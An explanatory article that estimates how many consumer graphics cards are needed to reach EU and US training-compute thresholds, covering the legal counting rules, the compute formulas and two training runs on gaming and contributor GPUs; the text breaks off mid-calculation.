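# How many consumer GPUs it takes to reach a regulatory training-compute threshold

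## Compute thresholds, gaming cards and the formula that links them

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a law attaches duties to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. The European Union set one at 10^25 operations in its AI Act, and California set one at 10^26. Developers normally train large models on data-center processors. Graphics cards for gaming PCs, also known as consumer GPUs (graphics processing units), do the same arithmetic more slowly, and anyone can buy them. The number of cards needed to reach a threshold depends on the card's speed, the share of that speed that training uses, and the length of the run. Reaching a threshold in 100 days takes between several thousand and a few hundred thousand cards.

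The number of cards needed affects whether such laws can be enforced. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks AI computing, points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that models trained over the internet will stay far behind the largest models. Governments can find a few massive data centers fairly easily, but they have no single site to inspect when the training runs on thousands of cards in private homes.

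### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it performs. The speed of a card or a fleet of cards is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s), and 1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. Many texts write "FLOPs" for both the total and the speed.

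Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters above a speed threshold. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes these clusters as single data centers with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. About 477,000 RTX 5090s, the top gaming card Nvidia launched in 2025, would have reached that theoretical speed, but the cluster rule would not have covered them if they were spread across people's homes. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending both thresholds, although state legislators later adopted the 10^26 figure.

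The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a practical reason for counting operations, even though the concern is what a model can do. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it early, since they have to reserve hardware before a large run begins. A high threshold also spares most small developers, because large runs are expensive. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7–10 million and one of 10^26 costs $70–100 million.

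The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy, and Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for the figures. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and a developer can derive a small model from a large one with a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models also do much of their computing after training, when they answer questions. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. These objections to the threshold as a measure of danger do not affect the number of cards needed to reach it, which follows from raw compute alone, meaning the operations actually performed.

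### The European thresholds

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept the 10^25 threshold, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

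A provider above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the automatic presumption and the duty to notify that comes with it, but may still face the other obligations if the Commission designates its model.

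The guidelines give a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which is not in the Act. The Commission uses it as an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

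The duties fall on the provider, which can be a person, a company, a public authority or any "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the cards are located. Even a free download can count as placing a model on the market if it is offered in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for the compute used in the modification at one-third of the original model's training compute.

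What goes into the total differs between the two European figures. For the 10^23 criterion, providers count only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. For 10^25 they count cumulatively. European Commission's *Recital 111*, from the Act's preamble, names pretraining (the long first stage on broad data), the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning (later training for particular behavior or tasks). The guidelines add detail that matters for scattered hardware:

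- If a model trains on synthetic data that is not public, the operations spent on generating the data count, including those for samples the developer threw away. On a natural reading this covers reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the scores they receive.
- If a developer merges several sets of weights (trained parameters), or starts from existing ones, the compute behind those weights counts too. Splitting one run among several groups and averaging the results would not lower the total.
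- Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models do not count. Neither does the training of a larger "teacher" model from which a developer distills a smaller one.
- Recomputation does not count. Software on cards with little memory often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later, and providers may leave out this second calculation.

Companies could abuse some of these exclusions. Harned described how a company could keep a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP off the EU market and sell only its smaller student there. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes accounting proposals with similar exclusions, arguing that leaving out recomputation and discarded branches lets developers hide substantial parts of their work from oversight. Of the two, recomputation is more relevant to gaming cards because their small memory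 makes it common. The hardware may therefore perform noticeably more operations than the provider has to report.

### The American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so it is less clear than in Europe whether the operations that generate it count.

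SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on it. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess the definitions and recommend any changes to the legislature.

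New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same compute threshold and revenue cutoff. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will cover models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, with an exemption for academic research at the state's accredited universities.

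The New York State Senate's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". A network of volunteers that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP on home computers could therefore be a frontier developer, with a duty to publish a transparency report and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But a network without revenue would be unlikely to face the bill's civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, because that clause covers only large frontier developers.

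Illinois has also adopted the 10^26 figure, according to Maldonado, and it appears in at least two federal drafts, including Rep. Trahan's office's *The Frontier Act* (2026). However, an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

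### Two ways to estimate a run

The EU guidelines describe two methods and leave providers free to use any other, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgment. One method starts from the model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A language model reads text in word fragments called tokens. To make its prediction for each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^13), or about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU threshold.

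The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should use the number of active parameters. It also omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The guidelines treat this work as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the context length. Almost any model would meet that condition, and the wording looks like a mistake. In the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, the condition applies to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a width of 8,192, the omitted work equals the counted work at a context of about 98,000 tokens, so the formula can greatly underestimate the compute needed to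 train on very long texts.

The other method starts from the hardware. The European Commission writes it as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of cards, L the duration in seconds, H the theoretical peak speed of a card and U the average utilization:

**training compute = cards × seconds × peak speed × utilization**

If the fleet mixes several types of card, H is the average of their peaks, weighted by the number of each. If cards join and leave, the provider applies the formula to each period with a constant number of cards and adds up the results. Both rules suit a volunteer network, whose size may change by the hour. Its organizers would still find it difficult to estimate the total before the run starts, as they should under the guidelines, because they cannot know how many people will take part. In that case, they should track the total during training and notify the Commission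 within two weeks of it becoming clear that the model will cross the threshold.

Rearranged, the same formula gives the number of cards:

**cards = threshold ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)**

The guidelines refer only to "GPU utilisation", a name that common monitoring tools use for the percentage of time a card is busy. A card can be busy all the time and still reach only a third of its rated peak, because it spends much of that time moving data. The suitable measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is useful training operations per second divided by the rated peak. MFU leaves out recomputation, in line with the EU counting rules.

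### Which peak speed to use

A graphics card has a different peak speed for each number format. Training has long used 16-bit numbers. 8-bit numbers are less precise, but recent cards process them twice as fast. The card multiplies thousands of pairs of these numbers and adds up the products, a step called accumulation. Training normally keeps the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors do not build up. Nvidia halves the speed of 32-bit accumulation on its gaming cards, but not on the H100, a widely used data-center GPU.

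The following figures come from Nvidia's specifications and architecture white papers. All are for dense arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation.

| Card (year of launch) | 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | Memory | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 71 | no 8-bit floating point | 24 GB | 350 W |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 165 | 330 | 24 GB | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 209.5 | 419 | 32 GB | 575 W |
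| H100 SXM (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 700 W |

One H100 has the same peak 16-bit speed as 4.7 RTX 5090s or about 14 RTX 3090s. The RTX 5090 draws almost four times as much power per unit of peak speed as the H100, and it is no more efficient than the RTX 4090. A faster gaming card would reduce the number needed in proportion to its dense peak speed.

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 with 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is 16 times the 16-bit figure in the table. The use of 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of eight, and sparsity, a technique in which the card skips half of the weights because they are zero, accounts for the other factor of two. Sparsity is useful for running a finished model, but ordinary pretraining uses dense matrices, and although 4-bit training is possible, 16 and 8 bits are the established formats. Using the advertised figure in the formula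 would therefore give only one-sixteenth of the number of cards needed. AI TOPS figures also cannot be compared directly between generations. The RTX 4090's 1,321 AI TOPS refer to 8-bit numbers, so the RTX 5090 appears to be 2.5 times as fast, although its dense 16-bit peak is only 27% higher.

The number format doesn't affect the legal count. The EU guidelines count all operations equally whatever their precision, and the American definitions include integer operations. A fleet that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach a threshold in as little as half the time.

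### A worked example

The standard case is a 100-day run on RTX 5090s, assuming the cards achieve 40% of their 16-bit peak. Each card performs 0.40 × 209.5 × 10^12, or 8.38 × 10^13, useful operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 7.24 × 10^20 FLOP per card, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 13,800 cards.

The result moves in inverse proportion to both time and utilization:

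| Share of 16-bit peak | 30 days | 100 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92,100 | 27,600 | 7,600 |
| 40% | 46,000 | 13,800 | 3,800 |
| 60% | 30,700 | 9,200 | 2,500 |

*RTX 5090 cards needed for 10^25 FLOP.*

For the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, every entry is ten times as large, so the standard case needs 138,000 cards. Reaching the Commission's 10^23 criterion takes only 138 cards, which a small company or a university could buy. A proposed limit of 10^24 would take about 1,400.

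On paper, the easiest way to reduce the number of cards is to train for longer. A group with 3,800 cards could reach the EU threshold within a year, though by then better training methods and newer hardware would have made part of its work obsolete. The formula does not include memory or network speed. A model of 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in 16-bit form, more than four times the memory of an RTX 5090, before counting the additional data that training keeps in memory. Several cards have to share such a model and exchange results constantly, and the time they spend waiting for one another lowers utilization.

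This makes the assumed 40% the least certain number in the example. If the fleet achieved 25%, the run would end at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well short of the threshold and outside the 30% margin that the guidelines allow. Measured values on RTX 5090s differ by more than a factor of four. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in 8-bit arithmetic on up to 96 cards. Their rate works out at about 192 TFLOP/s per card, which is 92% of the 16-bit peak and 46% of the 8-bit peak. A run over internet connections reached about 21% of the 16-bit peak.

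## Puro-2B: gaming cards in one cluster

The rate of 192 TFLOP/s per card comes from a run at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Luo and colleagues reported in August 2026. They trained Puro-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first phase ran for 10.4 days on 24 RTX 5090s. Yanfu Investments then helped the team obtain more hardware, and the second phase ran for 7.2 days on 96 cards. The two phases took a total of 22,514 card-hours, which the team values at about $6,900. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, Puro-2B scores between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small models that Alibaba released in 2024.

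The formula based on model size gives 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP, for the run. This is about one-sixth of the European Commission's 10^23 criterion and one six-hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The hardware formula gives almost the same total, 1.66 × 10^22 FLOP, from 6,009 card-hours at 238 TFLOP/s and 16,505 at 192 TFLOP/s. This suggests that the reported speeds refer to useful training work, which is the work that counts toward the thresholds.

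Each server in the cluster holds eight cards. Gaming cards lack NVLink, the fast direct connection between Nvidia's data-center GPUs, so cards within a server exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards in a PC. InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, connects the servers at 400 Gbit/s per server, or 50 Gbit/s per card.

The team also chose methods that need little communication. It trained several replicas (full copies of the model) at once, each on different text. Within each replica, it used pipeline parallelism, which splits the layers among a few cards that pass intermediate results along. It avoided tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among cards and makes them exchange data many times per layer.

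### Why the speed fell on 96 cards

The median speed was 238 TFLOP/s per card on 24 cards and 192 TFLOP/s on 96. Four times as many cards therefore trained the model only 3.2 times as fast.

In each training step, the cards process a batch of text, calculate how the parameters should change (the gradients) and combine their results before the next step begins. The team kept the batch at about 6.3 million tokens in both phases. With 96 cards, each did a quarter as much work per step as before, and the average step shortened from about 13 seconds to 4. The time for combining gradients did not shrink in proportion, so it took up a larger share of each step. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost efficiency to this and to Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that extra processors cannot speed up limits the total gain.

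The longer pipeline probably contributed too. Each replica was split across two cards in the first phase and four in the second. At the start of a step, the later cards are idle until the first results reach them. At the end, they finish before the earlier cards because gradients are calculated backward, from the last card to the first. If the cards were evenly loaded, this idle time would be 1.5% of the step in the first phase and almost 9% in the second, by the standard formula. That increase would explain about a third of the drop.

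The drop does not extrapolate directly to larger fleets. With the same batch, 6,000 cards would outnumber the sequences of text in each step, so a larger run would need a larger batch. A larger batch gives each card more work between exchanges, which restores some of the speed. But batch size has a practical limit, because beyond a certain point extra text in each step improves the model less and less.

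### What 73% utilization refers to

The paper gives a utilization of about 73%, which is a share of neither the 16-bit nor the 8-bit peak. Puro-2B's training used 8-bit numbers for 72% of its operations and 16-bit numbers for the rest, including the comparison of tokens with one another and the output layer. The team therefore calculated the speed that a perfectly used card would reach on this mixture:

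**weighted peak = 1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 419 + 0.28 ÷ 209.5) ≈ 327 TFLOP/s**

The 16-bit operations make up 28% of the work but take about 44% of the time, because each takes twice as long as an 8-bit one. The peak for this mix is 327 TFLOP/s. The 24-card phase reached 238 TFLOP/s, or 73% of that peak, and the 96-card phase reached 192 TFLOP/s, or 59%. The earlier figures of 92% of the 16-bit peak and 46% of the 8-bit peak describe the same 192 TFLOP/s. In the hardware formula, each percentage gives the right throughput only when multiplied by the peak it was calculated from. Multiplying 73% by the 8-bit peak, for example, gives 306 TFLOP/s, which neither phase reached.

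In the team's tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit format made training 1.36 times as fast, less than the doubling implied by the rated peaks. Part of the work remained in 16 bits, and converting numbers between the formats takes time. If the same factor applied to the 96-card phase, pure 16-bit training would have run at about 141 TFLOP/s.

### Larger models on one machine

A model with 2 billion parameters fits easily on a gaming card. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) tests whether larger models can also be trained efficiently on such cards. LLMQ is software for training on the cards in a single computer, and its utilization figures use the same kind of weighted peak as Puro-2B's. The speeds in the last column are calculated from the measured tokens per second, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

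| Hardware | Model size | Utilization | Tokens per second | TFLOP/s per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 7 billion | 70% | 1,400 | about 60 |
| One RTX 4090 | 7 billion | 61% | 4,300 | about 180 |
| Four RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 51% | 3,400 | about 160 |

None of these models would normally fit in the cards' memory during training. The software saves memory by recomputing some intermediate results. It also moves much of the remaining data to the computer's main memory and fetches it back while the card does other calculations. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the 16 GB card takes about 54 GB of main memory, which is close to the limit of a high-end gaming PC.

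The cheapest card, the RTX 5060 Ti, has the highest utilization because it has about a third of the RTX 4090's computing speed but the same connection to main memory, so transfers finish before the card needs the data. High utilization is therefore no reason to prefer a card, since three RTX 5060 Tis do about as much training as one RTX 4090.

These results weaken the objection that only tiny models run efficiently on gaming hardware. A model 16 times the size of Puro-2B reached half of the weighted peak on four older cards. But the tests covered only single machines, where data never has to cross a network. At the measured speed, the four-card workstation would need about 485 years to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

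### From the cluster rate to a number of cards

The 96-card phase gives the better starting point for a large fleet, since the 24-card figure comes from only three servers. At this cluster rate of 192 TFLOP/s, one card performs the following amount of training in the standard 100-day run:

**1.92 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.66 × 10^21 FLOP**

Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 6,000 cards (10^25 ÷ (1.66 × 10^21)). That is 14.5 million card-hours, which would cost about $4.5 million at the paper's price of $0.31 per hour. For other thresholds, the number of cards and the cost scale in proportion.

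| Training compute | RTX 5090s for 100 days | Card-hours | Cost at $0.31 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (Commission's criterion for general-purpose models) | 60 | 145,000 | $45,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP (proposed limit) | 600 | 1.45 million | $450,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 6,000 | 14.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 60,000 | 145 million | $45 million |

Reaching the EU threshold takes fewer than half the 13,800 cards in the earlier example, which assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak. Much of the difference comes from the 8-bit format. At the 141 TFLOP/s estimated for pure 16-bit training, the run would take about 8,200 cards.

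Only the first row is within the range the Tsinghua team has demonstrated. The team's 96 cards would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 63 days, and a company or university with a similar cluster could do the same. The EU threshold requires 63 times as many cards as the team used, and the American thresholds require about 630 times as many.

### What $0.31 per hour covers

The hourly price is the team's estimate of what it costs to own and run a card. Luo and colleagues spread their spending on hardware and electricity over five years to get 12,000 yuan (about $1,760) per month for an eight-card server. They say some private providers confirmed similar rents, but no one can order 6,000 cards at that price.

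It also covers only the two final training phases. The team leaves out:

- the collection and preparation of the training data
- small-scale experiments, and exploratory or failed runs
- evaluation and any later training of the finished model
- processors, storage and networking
- the researchers' work, taxes and other costs of ownership.

Some of these would matter more in a larger project. Before a 100-day run, a developer would want to test its methods on smaller models, and a network for 750 servers is itself a large purchase.

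Market rents differ by more than a factor of five. HPC-AI's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 ALIVE ON CLOUD* page lists cards in eight-card servers from $0.62 per hour, so the EU run would cost $9 million. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* page lists $0.69 to $1.39, or $10–20 million for the run. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* reports the lowest rent, $0.25 at SaladCloud, which is below the paper's price. But SaladCloud gets many of its cards from consumers' machines, which are unlikely to share the fast network behind the cluster rate.

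Supply may be a bigger obstacle than rent. Lium's marketplace had 134 RTX 5090s available, about 2% of the number needed, when its *Rent RTX 5090 GPUs by the Hour* page showed prices of $0.50 to $0.85 per hour.

Buying the cards costs much more up front. The cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599 on 15 November 2026, more than three times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price, 6,000 cards cost about $40 million, without servers or a network. The paper's method charges a 100-day run for only one-eighteenth of the cards' five-year life, so it suits an owner who has other work for them afterward. A group that bought the cards for a single run would have to resell them to bring its cost close to $4.5 million.

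Anyone placing such an order would also face a tight market. Graphics card prices rose 35% within three months, and RTX 5090 supply was reportedly severely constrained, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

These prices also affect whether gaming cards are a better deal than data-center hardware. Luo and colleagues calculate that an RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much peak computing speed per dollar as an H200, a newer version of the H100 with more memory. However, they compare their own cost for the RTX 5090 with a public rental price of $4.00 per hour for the H200. If the RTX 5090 is also rented, its advantage falls to about 1.4 times at HPC-AI's price of $0.62 per hour, and at Runpod's $1.39 the H200 offers more speed per dollar. For anyone who has to rent, then, availability is a stronger reason than cost to use gaming cards.

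### Why 6,000 cards is a floor

The estimate of 6,000 cards assumes that a run about 600 times as large as Puro-2B's would be just as efficient per card. Several differences make this unlikely.

A developer aiming for 10^25 FLOP would choose a much larger model than Puro-2B, because a model with 2 billion parameters would have to train on about 830 trillion tokens to use that much compute. Puro-2B fits on two to four cards, but a larger model would need many more because each card has only 32 GB of memory. Each additional pipeline stage adds waiting time and data to transfer. The Tsinghua team writes that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for communication and memory, and it makes no claim about how its method scales to larger models.

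A fleet of 6,000 cards would also need 750 servers with the same fast InfiniBand connections, and the switches between them would have to carry far more traffic than in a cluster of 12 servers. The Puro-2B team had specially tuned its servers, and cards in a standard installation would exchange data more slowly.

Breakdowns matter more in a large fleet too. If each card failed once in five years on average, a card would fail every 19 days in a cluster of 96, but about every seven hours in a fleet of 6,000. In ordinary synchronized training, the other cards sit idle until the software has replaced the failed one and reloaded a saved copy of the model. The 22,514 card-hours include only active training, so they exclude any such delays.

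Large fleets of data-center GPUs can overcome these problems. *Democratizing AI* (2025) lists a benchmark in which 12,288 Nvidia A100s, an older data-center GPU, trained a network of 175 billion parameters at 55% of their peak speed. That is close to the 59% that 96 gaming cards reached on a far smaller network. But an A100 has 80 GB of memory and exchanges data with other GPUs in its server at up to 600 GB/s, compared with 128 GB/s for an RTX 5090. Nobody has yet shown that thousands of gaming cards can each sustain the rate reached in the 96-card cluster. At half that rate, reaching the EU threshold would take 12,000 cards.

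The floor of 6,000 cards applies to the RTX 5090 and to training methods that people have already used on it. About 2,800 cards would be enough if they ran at their full 8-bit peak, but no training run achieves that. Reliable training in 4-bit arithmetic or a faster gaming card could also lower the number.

### Nvidia's license

A fleet of this kind would also conflict with Nvidia's terms of use. Buyers own their cards, but the cards need Nvidia's licensed driver software to work at full speed. In its driver license agreement of 25 February 2025, Nvidia states that the software for its GeForce gaming cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The agreement also restricts the software to GeForce cards that the user owns and generally forbids commercial hosting. A separate GeForce software license on Nvidia's website makes one exception, for blockchain processing.

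The agreement does not define a data center. When Nvidia introduced the restriction around the end of 2017, a spokesperson described data centers as larger deployments, "often in multi-server racks", that give many users access to always-on GPUs. The company also said it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or research uses below "data center scale", according to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018). This leaves room for argument about a university cluster with a few servers, but very little about 750 servers in one building.

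The license is a private contract with Nvidia, and breaching it does not trigger any duties under the AI Act. If a user violates the license, it ends automatically and the user must stop using the software. However, Nvidia said in 2018 that it would contact such users and discuss their needs case by case, and several companies openly rent out RTX 5090s. A developer who wanted to remain unnoticed would still have reason to avoid a dispute with Nvidia. The restriction does not mention cards in people's homes, but cards there lack the fast network on which the cluster rate depends.

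## Pluralis-8B: gaming cards in people's homes

A good home internet connection carries about 200 Mbit/s, while each card in the Tsinghua cluster had 50 Gbit/s, or 250 times as much. Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training AI models over the internet, tested how much training is possible over such slow links. Its model Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on about 500 billion tokens from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join, and the run used 330 contributor nodes with one card each. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times in the 40 days, yet the run maintained a speed of about 170,000 tokens per second.

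The home rate of 44 TFLOP/s per RTX 5090 comes from this run. The word "home" somewhat overstates the evidence, because Pluralis itself supplied more than half of the computing power, and many of the contributors' cards were not gaming cards and very likely were not in anyone's home.

### How the system works

Pluralis's training system, Agora, uses pipeline parallelism and divides the model's 32 layers into seven stages: a head with six layers, five body stages with four each, and a tail with six. Each card holds only one stage. Epoch AI sees this as the approach's main advantage, because cards with little memory can take part without limiting the model's size. Between 8 and 16 cards hold copies of each stage and work on different text.

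Programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, direct the work:

1. A trainer sends a sequence of 4,096 tokens to a card in the head stage, which runs its layers and returns the intermediate results.
2. The trainer forwards these results to a card in the next stage, and so on up to the tail, where a card compares the model's predictions with the actual text.
3. The trainer then visits the same cards in reverse order. Each one recomputes its intermediate results and works out how its parameters should change.
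4. Once the cards in a stage have together processed 2,048 sequences, which takes about 50 seconds, each card updates its own copy of the parameters.
5. After every 20 updates, the cards in a stage average 5% of their parameters with one another while training continues.

Without compression, the intermediate results for one sequence would total 671 megabits at every boundary between stages. Sending them at 200 Mbit/s would take more than three seconds, while a card in a body stage typically finishes its calculation in less than 0.3 seconds. Pluralis reduces the data about 100-fold by changing the model itself. Each layer of an ordinary model of this width can change all 5,120 numbers that represent a token independently, but in Pluralis-8B the changes have to lie along about 51 shared directions, so the next card can reconstruct the full list exactly from 51 numbers per token. This restriction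 makes the model somewhat less flexible. Without it, a model of the same dimensions would have about 12 billion parameters.

The sparse averaging in step 5 solves a similar problem. Copies of a stage drift apart because each learns from different text, and ordinary training prevents this by combining all gradients at every step. A body stage has about 900 million parameters. Sending them all at 200 Mbit/s would take almost two and a half minutes, three times as long as a training step, while sending 5% takes about seven seconds. Each round covers a different 5%, so averaging all the parameters takes 20 rounds, or 400 steps.

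Trainers measure how quickly each card returns its results, send more text to the faster cards, and switch to another copy of the stage when a card stops responding. About 745 trainers ran at once because each handles only one sequence at a time. Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors left simultaneously. The training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, rose and then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

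Pluralis kept the most sensitive jobs for its own cards. Only they ran the head and tail stages and calculated the averages, so an unreliable contributor could not spoil a round for everyone else. A central server decided who could join and checked that applicants ran unmodified software, but according to Pluralis' *Overview*, Agora has no defense yet against participants who set out to disrupt training.

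The entry requirements were high for a home computer: a card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a 200 Mbit/s connection and a round-trip delay (latency) of no more than 80 milliseconds. In simulations, averaging failed more often at 50 or 100 Mbit/s. According to Pluralis' *Requirements*, the latency limit effectively restricted the run to North America. Home users also had to configure their routers to accept incoming connections.

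### Who supplied the computing power

Two descriptions of the run seem hard to reconcile. Avraham and colleagues describe the contributor nodes as predominantly consumer GPUs. In a snapshot of Pluralis's public dashboard, the company accounted for 92% of the fleet's rated speed and contributors for only 8%.

The snapshot dates from early in the run, when the training loss was 2.92, compared with 2.41 at the end. Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps alone, and contributors had apparently only begun to join when the snapshot was taken. Their share then grew considerably. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the fleet had a rated 16-bit speed of 39,749 TFLOP/s, equivalent to 40 H100s. The 24 cards that Pluralis used for the head and tail were rated at about 504 TFLOP/s each, which matches Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. Pluralis also kept four cards in each body stage. If those were the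 same type, the company supplied about 56% of the rated speed and contributors 44%.

A cap of 60 contributors at a time limited their share. Of the 612 clients that asked to join, counted by internet address, 404 never got in.

Gaming cards (RTX 4090s and 5090s) made up 55% of the contributor nodes over the whole run. The rest were professional cards, which are considerably faster. In late May, gaming cards were about half of the contributor fleet but provided about 30% of its rated speed, and 13% of the rated speed of the whole fleet once Pluralis's own cards are included. By late June, they had fallen to about 40% of the contributor nodes.

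Many of the gaming cards were probably rented. Pluralis' *Agora Client* guide explains how to rent an RTX 4090 on the marketplace Vast.ai, and warns that a "residential-grade uplink is not enough". The median contributor machine had a download speed of 703 Mbit/s and 504 GB of main memory, which is typical of servers. The run therefore shows that training works over internet connections with cards that join and leave, but it is weaker evidence that training works on gaming PCs in people's homes.

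### Total compute, speed and utilization

The list of runs on Pluralis' *What is Agora?* page gives a slightly higher token count than the paper, 531.8 billion. With that figure, the formula based on model size gives:

**6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (5.318 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP**

Avraham and colleagues report a measured total of 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. Their figure may include the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which the formula omits. That would roughly explain the difference from the formula's estimate. By either count, the run reached less than a third of the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion.

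At 170,000 tokens per second, the same rule gives a training speed of about 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8,800 TFLOP/s. The average over all 40 days was 10–15% lower because the run took time to reach full speed and slowed down twice when it lost contributors or trainers.

Estimates of utilization range from 20.5%, on the dashboard, to 24.2%, the paper's figure for the fastest part of the run. Dividing 8,800 TFLOP/s by the rated 39,749 TFLOP/s gives 22%. For steady operation, 21% is a slightly cautious value.

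The team also compared Agora with H100s on a fast network training Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. For every 10^12 operations the cards could have performed at their rated peak, Agora processed 4.2 tokens, about 63% of the H100s' 6.7. The dashboard's utilization figures make Agora look only about half as efficient, apparently because the 40% it lists for the H100s includes the work of comparing tokens and its figure for Agora does not. By the six-operations rule, the H100s reached about 32%, which is consistent with the 63%.

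The 21% is an average over very different cards. The head and tail stages, where Pluralis used only its own cards, reached 36–39%. The body stages reached about 20%, and contributors' cards probably did worse than that, because each body stage also included four well-connected Pluralis cards. A contributor's card processed about 80 sequences per minute on average, which allows a rough estimate of its speed:

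**6 × (9 × 10^8) × 4,096 × 80 ÷ 60 ≈ 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s**

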